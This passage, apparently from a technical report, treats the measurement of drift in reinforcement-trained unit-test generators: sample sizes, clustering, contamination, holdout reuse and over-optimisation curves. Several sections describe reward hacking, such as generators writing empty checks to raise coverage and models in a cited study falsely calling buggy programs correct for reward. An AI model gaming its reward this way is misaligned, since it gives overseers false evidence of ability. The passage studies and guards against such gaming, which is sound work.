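Rewarding branch coverage would invite the empty checks described earlier, despite its correlation of 0.861. The correlation would then disappear, because it came from models that were not being optimized for coverage. Mutation score is harder to exploit, since a test has to detect a wrong result to kill a mutant. But a generator could still raise its score by learning the list of mutation operators, without gaining the broader ability that made the better models in Zhao and colleagues' study good at both.

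Their comparison within one model does not resemble training either. Each group of 100 methods used the same model, which had not been trained on mutants, so the groups differed mainly in which methods they contained. Two checkpoints run on the same methods differ instead in what the model has learned. Neither the weak correlation nor the strong one is therefore evidence of whether training on mutants works.

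Papadakis and colleagues' comparison of random suites with the top tenth by mutation score comes somewhat closer to optimisation. This mild selection improved detection for most bugs. Reinforcement learning selects much more strongly, over thousands of updates, and Karwowski and colleagues' results show that mild selection can help even if further optimisation causes drift.

The other comes from the automatic tools in Just and colleagues' study. One of them, EvoSuite, searches for tests that meet a chosen goal. Suites it built to cover branches detected the real bug 21.1% of the time, with an average of 21 tests. Suites it built to kill mutants did so 24.1% of the time, but with an average of 171 tests, about eight times as many. However, EvoSuite starts a new search for each program, whereas a trained generator carries learned habits from one program to the next.

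The missing experiment is fairly simple. Researchers could save checkpoints throughout a training run such as MIST-RL's, fix the number of tests per function, and measure the mutation score and the detection of human-written bugs at each checkpoint. If both rose at first, but then only the mutation score kept rising, the checkpoint where this began would show how much a generator can be optimised for the mutation score before higher scores stop reflecting better bug detection.

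## How many held-out faults are needed

A developer who scores each checkpoint on held-out faults has to distinguish a real drop in the score from chance variation. With 200 faults, a drop of 10 percentage points will usually be large enough to distinguish, but a drop of three points usually won't.

### Comparing two checkpoints on the same faults

Suppose an earlier and a later checkpoint both write tests for the same 200 faults, with these results:

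| | Later checkpoint detects | Later checkpoint misses |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint detects | 60 | 35 |
| Earlier checkpoint misses | 15 | 90 |

The detection rate falls from 47.5% (95 faults) to 37.5% (75 faults). The checkpoints agree on 150 faults, so the loss comes from the other 50.

Let a be the share of faults that only the earlier checkpoint detects, and b the share that only the later one detects. Here a = 0.175 and b = 0.075. The total disagreement is s = a + b = 0.25, and the loss is d = a − b = 0.10. The sample size follows in three steps:

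1. Give each fault a value of +1 if only the earlier checkpoint detects it, −1 if only the later one does, and 0 otherwise. These values average d and their squares average s, so their variance is s − d².
2. If training had changed nothing, the observed difference over n faults would vary around zero with a standard deviation of √(s/n). A test with a 5% rate of false alarms therefore reports a change when the difference exceeds 1.96·√(s/n) in either direction. For 200 faults, that threshold is 6.9 points.
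3. If the true loss is d, the observed difference varies around d with a standard deviation of √((s − d²)/n). It has an 80% chance of passing the threshold if d lies 0.84 of these standard deviations above it.

So d = 1.96·√(s/n) + 0.84·√((s − d²)/n), which rearranges to

n = [1.96·√s + 0.84·√(s − d²)]² / d².

The 80% chance of noticing a real loss is called the power. With s = 0.25, detecting a 10-point loss takes about 194 faults, a five-point loss about 783 and a three-point loss about 2,180. These figures use 0.8416 instead of the rounded 0.84. Halving the loss roughly quadruples the number of faults needed. A one-sided test, which can detect only losses, would take 153 faults instead of 194 for a 10-point loss.

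The statistics company Zarathu publishes R code for this formula, which it credits to a 1987 paper by Connor. Zarathu's example, with shares of 0.45 and 0.05, gives 23 pairs and can be used to check other implementations.

The calculation assumes the standard version of McNemar's test, which compares the two kinds of disagreement. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, a variant called mid-p needed at most three more pairs for the same power. The exact conditional version had considerably less power, so a developer using it would need more faults.

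### How often the checkpoints disagree

A developer can make a reasonable guess at s before running the checkpoints. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared over 100,000 pairs of language models on the same questions. For models of similar ability, the variance of the paired differences was usually close to p(1 − p), where p is their accuracy. When d is small, that variance nearly equals s, so p(1 − p) can serve as the guess. It is only a starting point, because Wang studied how often models answer correctly rather than how often their tests catch bugs.

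| Detection rate | s | Faults for a 10-point loss | For 5 points | For 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or 90% | 0.09 | Not possible | 281 | 783 |
| 20% or 80% | 0.16 | 124 | 500 | 1,390 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 194 | 783 | 2,180 |
| 50%, separate faults for each checkpoint | 0.50 | 391 each | 1,570 each | 4,360 each |

The top row has no entry for a 10-point loss because the loss can't exceed the total disagreement. A loss of a given number of points is easier to detect when the detection rate is low, but a five-point loss from a 10% detection rate is half of the faults the generator could catch. With separate sets, each checkpoint needs about twice as many faults (bottom row).

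The developer can improve on the guess for s by running the starting checkpoint twice. A model writes different tests each time, so the two runs will detect somewhat different faults even though the model hasn't changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a similar null test that compares two samples from the same model. Different checkpoints will probably disagree at least as often as two runs of one checkpoint, so this estimate of s may be a little low.

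### What the existing bug sets can detect

Solving the formula for d gives the smallest loss that a developer has an 80% chance of noticing. The table assumes that s = 0.25 and that the faults are independent.

| Fault set | Number of faults | Smallest detectable loss |
|---|---|---|
| BugsInPy, as filtered by Vathana and colleagues | 29 | 25 points |
| GitBug-Java | 199 | 9.9 points |
| BugsC++ | 209 | 9.6 points |
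| Defects4J methods selected by Zhao and colleagues | 318 | 7.8 points |
| BugsInPy, reproducible bugs | 342 | 7.5 points |
| Defects4J 3.0, all bugs | 854 | 4.8 points |

BugsC++ is a collection of C++ bugs that Ramos and colleagues included in their study of memorisation. With only 29 bugs, a loss would be detectable only if the later checkpoint did worse on nearly every bug where the two checkpoints' results differed.

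If the true loss is five points, a comparison on GitBug-Java's 199 bugs has only a 29% chance of detecting it. A result of "no significant change" is therefore weak evidence that the generator has kept its ability.

### Faults that share a function or a project

A mutation tool can produce 10,000 mutants in minutes, but even that many may not be enough if they are concentrated in a few functions. If training changes how the generator tests one function, many of that function's mutants may change from killed to missed together, and they then provide much less evidence than the same number of mutants in different functions.

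Let m be the number of faults in each group, and r the correlation between faults in the same group. If r = 0, faults in the same group are no more alike than any others, and if r = 1, they always change together. Grouping multiplies the variance by the **design effect**, 1 + (m − 1)r. Dividing the number of faults by the design effect gives the effective number, the number of independent faults that would be equally informative.

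With 10,000 mutants in 200 functions, m = 50. If r = 0.3, the design effect is 15.7 and the effective number of mutants is about 640. The smallest detectable loss rises from 1.4 to 5.5 points. Making ten times as many mutants in the same functions would raise the effective number only to about 660, because it cannot exceed the number of functions divided by r. Spreading the original 10,000 mutants over 2,000 functions would raise the effective number to about 4,500.

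The 318 methods that Zhao and colleagues selected come from 17 projects, an average of nearly 19 per project. With r = 0.05, the design effect is 1.89 and the effective number is about 169. The smallest detectable loss rises from 7.8 to 10.7 points.

These values of r are only illustrations. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured r for two benchmarks. It was about 0.74 for school maths problems made by changing details in the same template, and typically 0.034 for SWE-bench tasks from the same code repository. The score on 100 maths problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. Mutants of one function are probably more like problems from one template than like tasks from one repository.

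However, Qiu's values describe the scores of one model at a time. To compare checkpoints, r must be the correlation of the paired differences, the +1, 0 and −1 values in the derivation. If both checkpoints kill all the mutants of a simple function, the raw results within it are identical, but the differences are all zero and add no noise. *Design effect in multicenter studies* describes the same effect in medical trials. When every hospital gives both treatments, similarity between patients at the same hospital makes the comparison more precise.

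Differences can still be strongly correlated. In this example, each of five functions has ten mutants:

| Function | Only earlier checkpoint kills | Only later checkpoint kills | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The later checkpoint kills eight fewer of the 50 mutants, a loss of 16 percentage points, and nearly all of the loss comes from function A. If the mutants were independent, the standard error (the typical size of the chance variation in the difference) would be 6.5 points, and the loss would be significant at 2.4 standard errors.

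*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for a clustered standard error, which allows for this. The developer subtracts the average net loss per function, here 1.6, from each function's net loss and squares the results. The developer then adds the squares, takes the square root of the total, and divides it by the number of mutants. In the example, the clustered standard error is 14.6 points, so the loss is only 1.1 standard errors and could easily be due to chance. The design effect is the ratio of the squared standard errors, (14.6/6.5)², or about 5, so there is no need to calculate r.

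McNemar's test also has a clustered version, by Durkalski and colleagues. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* used it to compare patients' answers with their relatives', because each pair answered many questions.

### Uneven groups and too few groups

Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015) point out in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* that using the average group size understates the design effect when some groups are much larger than others. A better value for m is the sum of squared group sizes divided by the total number of faults, which gives large groups more weight.

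For GitBug-Java the correction is large, because traccar and jsoup supply 81 and 29 of the 199 bugs. Even if the other 53 projects share the rest as evenly as possible, the corrected value of m is 38, compared with an average of 3.6 bugs per project. With r = 0.05, the effective number drops from 176 to about 70, and the smallest detectable loss is over 16 points. The developer could raise the effective number to about 98 by keeping at most ten bugs from any project, even though this leaves only 109 bugs.

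A set with very few groups also contains little information about how much groups differ. A common way to calculate a margin of error is to resample whole groups at random and see how much the score varies. When Qiu tested this method on scores for single models, intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so 85% of the time with ten maths templates, 53% with two repositories and never with one.

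Intervals based on seventeen projects are better than intervals based on two, but they may still be too narrow. A developer can instead estimate r from pairs of earlier checkpoints and use it to widen the interval. In Qiu's SWE-bench experiments, results from three earlier systems were enough to predict the effect of grouping for a typical new system, although the predictions were less accurate for some systems.

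### Randomness in the generated tests

Some of the disagreement between checkpoints comes from which tests each one happens to write on a particular run. Running each checkpoint several times on every fault and averaging the results reduces this noise. Miller divides the variance of the paired differences into two parts:

v = ω² + (σ₁² + σ₂²)/K.

Here K is the number of runs per checkpoint, and σ₁² and σ₂² measure how much each checkpoint's result on the same fault varies between runs. The term ω² measures how much the true change in the chance of detection varies from fault to fault. Testing more faults reduces the effect of ω² on the average, but ω² itself stays the same however many runs are added. The number of faults needed is approximately (1.96 + 0.84)²·v/d².

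Suppose ω² = 0.05 and the run-to-run terms add up to 0.20, so that v = 0.25 with one run. With the 199 bugs in GitBug-Java, treated as independent, the smallest detectable loss would be:

| Runs per checkpoint | Smallest detectable loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 points |
| 5 | 6.0 points |
| 20 | 4.9 points |
| Unlimited | 4.4 points |

Repeated runs are most useful when faults are scarce. To detect a 10-point loss, each checkpoint could write one suite for each of about 200 faults or five suites for each of about 70. The second plan needs fewer faults but about 350 suites instead of 200, so a developer with plenty of new functions to mutate should add functions before repeating runs.

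Wang found that run-to-run noise was usually the larger part of the noise for the models in that study. One analysis compared two training runs from the same starting checkpoint on 500 SWE-bench tasks. With one answer per task, the runs differed by 1.7 standard errors. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints from each run raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors. Averaging over checkpoints would also work for a test generator, but it would make it harder to tell exactly when a loss began.

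The developer should average the results of the K runs, because counting a fault as detected if any run catches it would measure a suite K times as large. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, isn't a good substitute for more runs. Miller warns that doing so changes the model's behaviour and may only turn run-to-run noise into larger differences between questions. In one of Miller's examples, removing the randomness triples the variance that would remain even with unlimited runs.

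With enough runs, the developer will know almost exactly how well a checkpoint detects these 199 bugs, but the bugs are still only a sample. NIST's February 2026 report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models may differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the population. Drift concerns the population, because the held-out bugs stand in for bugs nobody has recorded yet. The margin of error must therefore include ω² as well as run-to-run noise.

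### Recent guidance on error bars

Miller recommends that developers report the paired difference with its standard error and 95% interval, along with the numbers of questions and groups. However, *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a 2026 study by Messing, which found that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small.

In Zhao and colleagues' comparison of Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without reasoning on buggy code, detections fell from 51 to 38 of the 318 methods, a drop of 4.1 points. The average detection rate was about 14%, so Wang's rule suggests s = 0.12. If the methods were independent, the standard error would be 1.9 points and the drop would be just significant. With r = 0.05 within projects, the standard error would be 2.7 points and the 95% interval would run from a loss of 9.3 points to a gain of 1.1, so the drop may be real, but 318 methods are too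 few to confirm it.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), official guidance from NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union, recommends using power analysis in advance to check whether a benchmark has enough items. It also recommends balancing the number of items and repeated trials against the budget, but does not cover how to interpret results.

The Python library *evalci* (2026) calculates clustered standard errors and sample sizes. Its default sample-size formula treats the two checkpoints' results as independent, which could nearly double the number of faults it recommends for a paired comparison. The library's simulation option is a better choice because it accounts for faults that are easy or hard for both checkpoints.

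### Many similar faults or fewer different ones

A large held-out set can be insensitive if most of its faults duplicate the training faults. Suppose a fifth of the held-out faults are independent of the training faults, as judged by the earlier comparison of which tests kill which faults. If the generator's detection rate falls by 10 points on that fifth and doesn't change on the rest, the overall score falls by only 2 points.

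The number of faults needed then depends on how much noise the redundant faults add. If the checkpoints agree on every redundant fault, total disagreement is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, and the formula gives about 980 faults. About 196 of these are independent, almost the same number as a set without redundant faults would need. But the checkpoints will probably disagree on some redundant faults too, if only because their tests vary from run to run. If total disagreement stays at s = 0.25, the developer needs about 4,900 faults. That is about 25 times the original 194, because the loss is a fifth as large and the number of faults needed is inversely proportional to the square of the loss.

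The overall score could even rise. If the later checkpoint gains five points on the redundant four-fifths because it has learned the training faults better, that gain adds four points to the overall score. The loss on the independent faults subtracts two, so the developer sees a two-point improvement.

Scoring the independent faults separately is therefore better. With the 10,000 mutants in 200 functions, the smallest detectable loss was 5.5 points on the overall score. If only a fifth of the mutants are independent and the score on the rest doesn't change, the loss on that fifth would have to reach about 28 points to be detectable in the overall score. If the developer keeps only the 2,000 independent mutants, ten per function, then with the same s and r the effective number is about 540 and the smallest detectable loss is 6.0 points. This makes the comparison more than four times as sensitive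 to this kind of loss. The developer must choose the subset before comparing the checkpoints, since choosing the faults that show the biggest drop would produce a loss by selection.

Human-written bugs present the same choice on a smaller scale. With all 357 bugs from Just and colleagues' study, the smallest detectable loss is 7.4 points, compared with about 14 for the 95 uncoupled bugs alone. The full set is therefore better for finding a loss that affects all bugs equally. But if training on mutants harms only the detection of uncoupled bugs, the smaller set is better, because a 14-point loss on those bugs lowers the overall score by less than four points, too little for the full set to detect reliably.

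## Keeping training and model selection away from the held-out faults

Even a large held-out set gives misleading scores if its faults have influenced the model through the pretraining data, the reward data, the developers' decisions or the choice of checkpoint.

### Fixes in the pretraining data

The public repositories in a model's pretraining data contain both the fix for each recorded bug and the test that reveals it. Ramos and colleagues used three checks to see how much of this code the models of 2024 and earlier had memorised:

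- They looked up each project in TheStack, a public collection of code that several models trained on. It contained 80% of the Defects4J projects. For GitBug-Java, the share was 61.1% in the first version of TheStack and 38.9% in version 2.1.
- They measured negative log-likelihood, which is low when a model finds each next piece of text easy to predict. For CodeGen-multi, an older model, it was 5.63 times lower on Defects4J files than on new Java repositories.
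- They gave each model part of a file and checked whether its next five tokens (words or parts of words) matched the original. CodeGen-multi matched 82% of the time on Defects4J, 34 points more than on new repositories. From the opening lines of the fixed file for the bug Lang-39, it reproduced the next dozen lines, including the comments.

Llama 3.1, which trained on far more text, showed few signs of memorisation, but comparing text can miss memorisation. In one case, Llama 3.1 wrote the right code with an extra line break, which counted as a mismatch. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* compared a model that had trained on certain functions with an earlier version that had not, and found memorised logic that text comparison would miss.

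Memorisation can also produce correct answers. Among the correct patches that two older models wrote for Defects4J bugs, 78.83% of GPT-3.5's and 87.42% of CodeLlama-7b's were identical to the project's own fix. Some matches are expected, because a small bug often has one obvious fix. But when researchers changed the buggy code so much that the original fix should no longer have appeared, GPT-3.5 still produced it for 81.82% of the bugs and CodeLlama-7b for 88.24%.

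In *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026) rewrote buggy functions without changing their behaviour, for example by renaming variables or turning `for` loops into `while` loops. On Defects4J, all seven models had lower repair rates on the rewritten functions, with drops ranging from 4 points (GPT-4o) to 16 points (Llama 3.1). On the newer GitBug-Java, they tested three models and found no statistically significant drop.

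These results probably overstate the contrast. The three models could repair only 37, 17 and 15 of the GitBug-Java bugs, too few to rule out a drop of a few points. The averages also cover only bugs that a model repaired at least once in ten attempts on the original code, which inflates the original rate. A bug that a model repairs 5% of the time has a 40% chance of being included, and the bugs like this that are included will have an average repair rate of 12.5% in those ten attempts. In a second run they would average 5%, even with no rewriting. This could explain much of StarCoder2's drop from 13.9% to 6.1%. It can't explain Jsoup-15, a bug that Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired in all ten original attempts and in none after the rewriting.

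Newer models also memorise benchmark tasks. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) reports that every frontier model the company tested could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem statement for some tasks.

Most of this evidence concerns program repair, where the memorised fix is the answer. A test generator given the fixed code already has the fix in its prompt, so it would gain more from having memorised the test that reveals the fault. If it is given the buggy code, a memorised fix would help it identify the fault.

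Two checkpoints that share a base model can still benefit from memorisation to different degrees. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) examined Qwen models whose scores on a maths benchmark rose even when reinforcement learning used spurious rewards. The gains came mainly from memorised problems, and on a clean benchmark only correct rewards produced consistent gains. A test generator's score on old bugs could likewise rise because training makes it better at recalling tests from pretraining.

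To check for memorisation, a developer can rewrite the fixed and buggy versions of each function in the same way, keeping the function's name and parameters so that the same tests still run. If detection then drops more on old bugs than on recent ones, this suggests the model memorised the old ones. The developer can address this by relying on bugs fixed after the base model's training cutoff and reporting scores on older bugs separately.

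### UnLeakedTestBench

UnLeakedTestBench, which Wang and colleagues used to score Code-A1's test models, provides evidence about test generation itself. Huang, Zhang and colleagues built it from public Python code and describe it in *Benchmarking LLMs for Unit Test Generation from Real-World Functions* (2025). They kept functions that had many branches and did not depend on the rest of their projects. For each function, they searched a large public code collection for a test named after it, or for the word `assert` followed by its name. The 3,909 functions without a match form the benchmark. A companion set of 18,169 functions includes those with public tests.

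With five tests per function, twelve models killed an average of 40.21% of the mutants in UnLeakedTestBench and 50.80% in a sample of the companion set. Huang and colleagues attribute the gap to memorised tests. Another possible reason is that programmers write tests more often for functions that are easy to test.

The mutation scores are also inconsistent. The paper says the companion sample consists of all 3,909 clean functions plus 1,000 others. With a single test, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 16.60% on the clean functions and 46.06% on the sample. For both scores to be correct, it would have to score 161% on the other 1,000, so the size of the gap is unreliable.

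"Unleaked" refers only to the tests, since the functions come from a collection that many models train on. The search can also miss tests, such as one called `test_voting_age` that contains `self.assertEqual(can_vote(18), True)`, which matches neither pattern. Still, the benchmark removes the most obvious public tests, and Huang and colleagues do not publish their own reference tests, so those tests stay out of future training data.

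### Reward data from the same projects

A developer who makes training mutants from popular Java libraries may well include Commons Lang, the source of the bug Lang-14. The mutants could then include the change from `&&` to `||` that mimics this bug. A reward for killing that mutant would train the generator to catch a held-out bug, even though nobody copied anything from Defects4J.

The developer can check for overlap by comparing repository names and then the text of the functions, because projects often copy code from one another. Ramos and colleagues used MinHash, a fast method for finding near-duplicates, to remove new repositories that overlapped with older ones. MinHash would work equally well for finding overlap between training and held-out functions.

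The remedy is to assign whole projects to either training or measurement before making any mutants. It also helps to draw the training and measurement code from different kinds of source. For example, Wang and colleagues trained Code-A1 on 9,688 programming questions from the KodCode collection and tested it on about 390 functions from UnLeakedTestBench.

### Developers who react to the scores

Held-out faults can also influence training through the people who run it. Suppose the detection rate on these faults falls by six points. The developer adds statement-deletion mutants to the reward, and the rate recovers. The generator may have improved generally, or the new reward may just happen to suit these particular bugs. After several rounds of this, the developer is partly training on the held-out set.

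Reading the individual bugs is riskier than seeing the overall score. A developer who notices that the generator missed the doubling bug in the shipping function might add an operator that swaps neighbouring statements. Adding the operator may be a good change, but that kind of bug is no longer held out.

A log of who saw which scores, and what they changed afterwards, shows how much the held-out set has influenced development. Comparing the generator's gains on familiar and new faults, as described earlier, helps show whether the developers have tuned to the familiar ones. The remedy is to give developers a separate set for tuning and limit what they see of the other sets.

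### Choosing the best checkpoint

Picking the checkpoint with the highest held-out score inflates that score even if nobody changes the reward. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true detection rate of 30%, and the developer scores each one on 318 faults. Each score has a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 318), or 2.6 points. The highest of 20 independent, normally distributed scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value, so the best checkpoint looks about 4.8 points better than it is.

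Different checkpoints' scores on the same faults are usually correlated, because some faults are easy for every checkpoint and others are hard. A correlation of c multiplies the inflation by √(1 − c). The earlier rule of thumb that two similar models disagree on about p(1 − p) of the faults corresponds to c = 0.5.

| Number of equally good checkpoints | Inflation if errors are independent | Inflation if c = 0.5 |
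|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 points | 1.0 points |
| 5 | 3.0 points | 2.1 points |
| 20 | 4.8 points | 3.4 points |
| 100 | 6.4 points | 4.6 points |

This inflation can hide a real loss or suggest one that didn't happen. If the developer uses the best of 20 checkpoints as the baseline, the next checkpoint will seem to have lost 3.4 points on average, even if it is just as good.

The developer should score the best checkpoint on faults that were not used to choose it. Rerunning it on the same faults is not enough, because it may just happen to suit them. To keep the held-out faults for this check, the developer can choose checkpoints using a separate tuning set or a fixed rule, such as taking the last one.

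### Releasing less of the score

Statisticians and competition organisers have developed ways to consult a hidden set repeatedly while revealing little about it. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a reusable holdout, a program that compares a score on an open set with the same score on a protected set. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, the program returns the open-set score, so the user learns only that the scores are close. If the difference is larger, it returns the protected-set score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. The program stops returning scores when the budget runs out.

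In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) propose a simpler rule for competition leaderboards. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the previous best by a margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. In the version that needs no tuning, the margin is one standard error of the difference between the two entries. For the 318 faults above, that is about 2.6 points.

The table applies both rules to five checkpoints, with a threshold of four points for the reusable holdout. For simplicity, it leaves out the random noise.

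| Checkpoint | Open set | Protected set | Reusable holdout shows | Ladder shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 31% | 30% | 31% |
| 2 | 33% | 32% | 33% | 31% |
| 3 | 37% | 35% | 37% | 35% |
| 4 | 39% | 33% | 33%, budget falls by 1 | 35% |
| 5 | 40% | 28% | 28%, budget falls by 1 | 35% |

The Ladder is useful for choosing a checkpoint, but it cannot detect drift because it never shows the decline after checkpoint 3. The reusable holdout does show the decline, provided the open set contains the same kind of faults as the protected set. If the open set contained training mutants and the protected set contained human-written bugs, the scores on the two sets would nearly always differ by more than the threshold, which would soon use up the budget.

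Dwork and colleagues tested the reusable holdout on data with random labels, where no classifier can be right more than 50% of the time. An analyst who used an ordinary holdout set both to select variables and to measure accuracy got a score of over 63%. The reusable holdout prevented this inflated score, though with the threshold they used, its answers could be off by up to four percentage points.

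The formal guarantee requires far more faults than any bug collection contains. By the paper's formula, keeping 100 answers within five points of the truth with 95% confidence takes about 5.5 million faults, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings in their experiment and still had 10,000 protected examples. With a few hundred bugs, the method can reduce overfitting but has no useful guarantee.

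Even in the worst case, the Ladder's error is guaranteed to grow only with the logarithm of the number of entries, while the error of a leaderboard that shows every score can grow with the square root. Blum and Hardt demonstrated the difference with an attack that submits random guesses, keeps those that score above average and combines them by majority vote. The ordinary leaderboard greatly inflated the combined guess's score, while the Ladder inflated it only slightly. The Ladder also barely changed the ranking when they applied it to 1,785 entries from a real contest.

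The protection weakens if one person has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A team of ten developers should therefore share one Ladder instead of running ten on the same faults.

For routine monitoring, a yes-or-no alarm may be enough. Dwork and colleagues describe a method called SparseValidate, which answers yes-or-no questions and stops after a set number of yeses. The question could be whether a checkpoint has lost at least ten points since the start of training. Until the first alarm, every answer is no, so the answers can't lead the developer to choose checkpoints that suit these faults. If each of 20 checks has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of any false alarm is at most 2%. However, the developer won't see a smaller loss building up.

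### Three sets of faults

A developer can combine these protections by keeping three sets of faults.

| | Tuning set | Monitoring set | Sealed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults | Withheld mutants, contest mistakes | Human-written bugs | The newest human-written bugs |
| Purpose | Choosing rewards, prompts and checkpoints | Checking regularly for drift | Confirming results once or twice a year |
| What developers see | Everything | An alarm or an overall score | One score for the chosen checkpoint |
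| After use | Stays in use | Joins the tuning set once its scores have changed the training | Joins the monitoring set |

Dividing one small collection equally would leave every set too small to detect smaller losses. Splitting the 318 faults into thirds, for example, would raise the smallest detectable loss from 7.8 to 13.5 points. The tuning set should instead use artificial faults and contest mistakes, which are plentiful, so that the human-written bugs can be saved for the monitoring and sealed sets. Each project should belong to only one set, and the training code should have no access to the monitoring or sealed faults.

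The developer should choose a checkpoint before opening the sealed set. Scoring five candidates on the sealed set and keeping the best would turn it into another tuning set. As bugs move out of the monitoring and sealed sets, newly fixed bugs can replace them.

A 2023 contest for fuzzers used a similar arrangement with two sets. Liu, Metzman and colleagues (2023), in *SBFT Tool Competition 2023*, describe how the organisers divided 53 open-source programs:

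| | Programs with a known bug | Programs for measuring code coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 5 | 24 |
| Private | 10 | 14 |

The eight entrants first tried their fuzzers on the public programs. The organisers then ran the fuzzers on the same programs and let entrants fix any remaining errors. For the final ranking, the organisers ran every fuzzer on both sets, with 20 runs of 23 hours on each program. To limit leaks, they chose bugs that the projects had fixed or disclosed within the previous year.

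Entrants did not need to see the private programs because the contest platform, FuzzBench, keeps a fuzzer's code separate from the programs it tests. A test generator is just as easy to separate, since the scoring program only has to send it a function and collect the tests.

The trial runs help the private set measure ability instead of set-up errors, but they don't catch every error. One fuzzer ranked first on 23 of the 38 coverage programs but covered almost nothing on three others, including one where it crashed immediately.

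The two fuzzers that found the most bugs each found 8 of the 15 in a typical run. Five of the 15 bugs were in public programs, so the combined total doesn't show how well either fuzzer did on programs its developers had never seen. Liu and colleagues could have shown this by reporting results for the five public bugs and the ten private ones separately.

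## Deciding from the scores whether drift has occurred

During training, a developer sees the generator's scores on the training faults and on the held-out faults. If the training score keeps rising while the held-out score stalls or falls, the cause may be drift, but it may also be chance, a harder batch of faults or a change in the share of valid tests. The developer has to rule out these other explanations before changing anything.

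### The shape of over-optimisation

The standard curves come from chatbots trained to please people. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model (a network that scores answers) in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models to imitate its preferences, then trained a language model to score well on a small one. As training went on, the small model's score (the proxy) kept rising, while the large model's score (the true objective) rose and then fell.

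For reinforcement learning, they found that the true score G follows

G(d) = d·(α − β·log d),

where α and β are constants and d measures how far training has moved the model's outputs from where they started. (It is the square root of the KL divergence between the two.) Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). By 2.7 times that distance, the whole gain has disappeared. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the curve looks like this:

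| Distance d | True score | Change from previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | – |
| 2 | 1.31 | +0.31 |
| 3 | 1.35 | +0.05 |
| 4 | 1.23 | −0.12 |
| 5 | 0.98 | −0.25 |

The proxy score rose roughly in proportion to d, so each row adds about the same amount to it. The true score first gains less per row (slower transfer), then hardly changes (a plateau), then drops (a fall), so shrinking gains in the true score are an early warning.

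Slower transfer and a fall in the true score can have different causes. Suppose the proxy equals the true score plus independent noise, where the true score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Each extra point on the proxy then brings half a point of true score on average, however far training goes. Such noise slows the gains but never reverses them. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the proxy failing on unfamiliar outputs. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. A test generator's gains may transfer slowly just because many mutants behave unlike real bugs, but a fall suggests that training is removing useful tests, such as the check that a function leaves the caller's list unchanged.

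*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits training methods that use no separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the amount of data limits the gain. With M human-style comparisons and a KL divergence of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K. It therefore plateaus once K passes about log M, and ten times as many comparisons raise log M by only 2.3. This work concerns learned preferences, whereas a mutation score comes from running tests, so a developer can use the shapes of these curves but not their constants.

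No published study appears to have scored a test generator on human-written bugs, or on withheld kinds of mutant, at successive checkpoints during training. *Honesty Is a Race* comes closest, because it repeatedly scored two code models on new programs containing familiar kinds of mutant. The models received a fixed reward for calling a program correct, whether or not it was, and a larger one for an input that exposed a bug. When the reward for exposing bugs was moderate, the share of buggy programs that the models called buggy fell nearly to zero, then recovered, and was still rising when training ended. A developer who stopped training at the low point would have wrongly concluded that the damage was lasting.

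With a larger reward, the share reached 93% for one model and 87% for the other, but both also flagged about half of the correct programs as buggy. Requiring a detecting test to also pass on the correct program guards against such false alarms.

### The transfer ratio

The transfer ratio τ is the gain on held-out faults divided by the gain on training faults over the same stretch of training:

τ = ΔH / ΔT.

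If the training score rises from 60% to 70% while the held-out score rises from 30% to 34%, τ is 0.4. Both checkpoints must write the same number of tests for the same faults.

When the two fault sets use different programs, their errors are independent, and the standard error of the ratio is approximately

SE(τ) = √(SE_H² + τ²·SE_T²) / ΔT,

where SE_H and SE_T are the standard errors of the two gains. With standard errors of 2.5 points for the held-out gain and 1 point for the training gain, SE(τ) is 0.25. The 95% interval runs from −0.10 to 0.90, which includes both no transfer and nearly full transfer. If the two sets share programs, the developer can instead resample whole programs many times and recalculate the ratio each time. When the training score has barely moved, the ratio is close to meaningless, and it is better to report the two gains separately.

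The ratio is useful when compared with the same run's earlier ratios on the same faults. A ratio below 1 isn't evidence of drift, since scores on held-out faults rarely improve as fast as scores on the faults that earn reward. A drop from 0.5 to 0.2 indicates slower transfer to the held-out faults, a ratio near zero indicates that held-out scores have levelled off, and a negative ratio indicates that they are falling.

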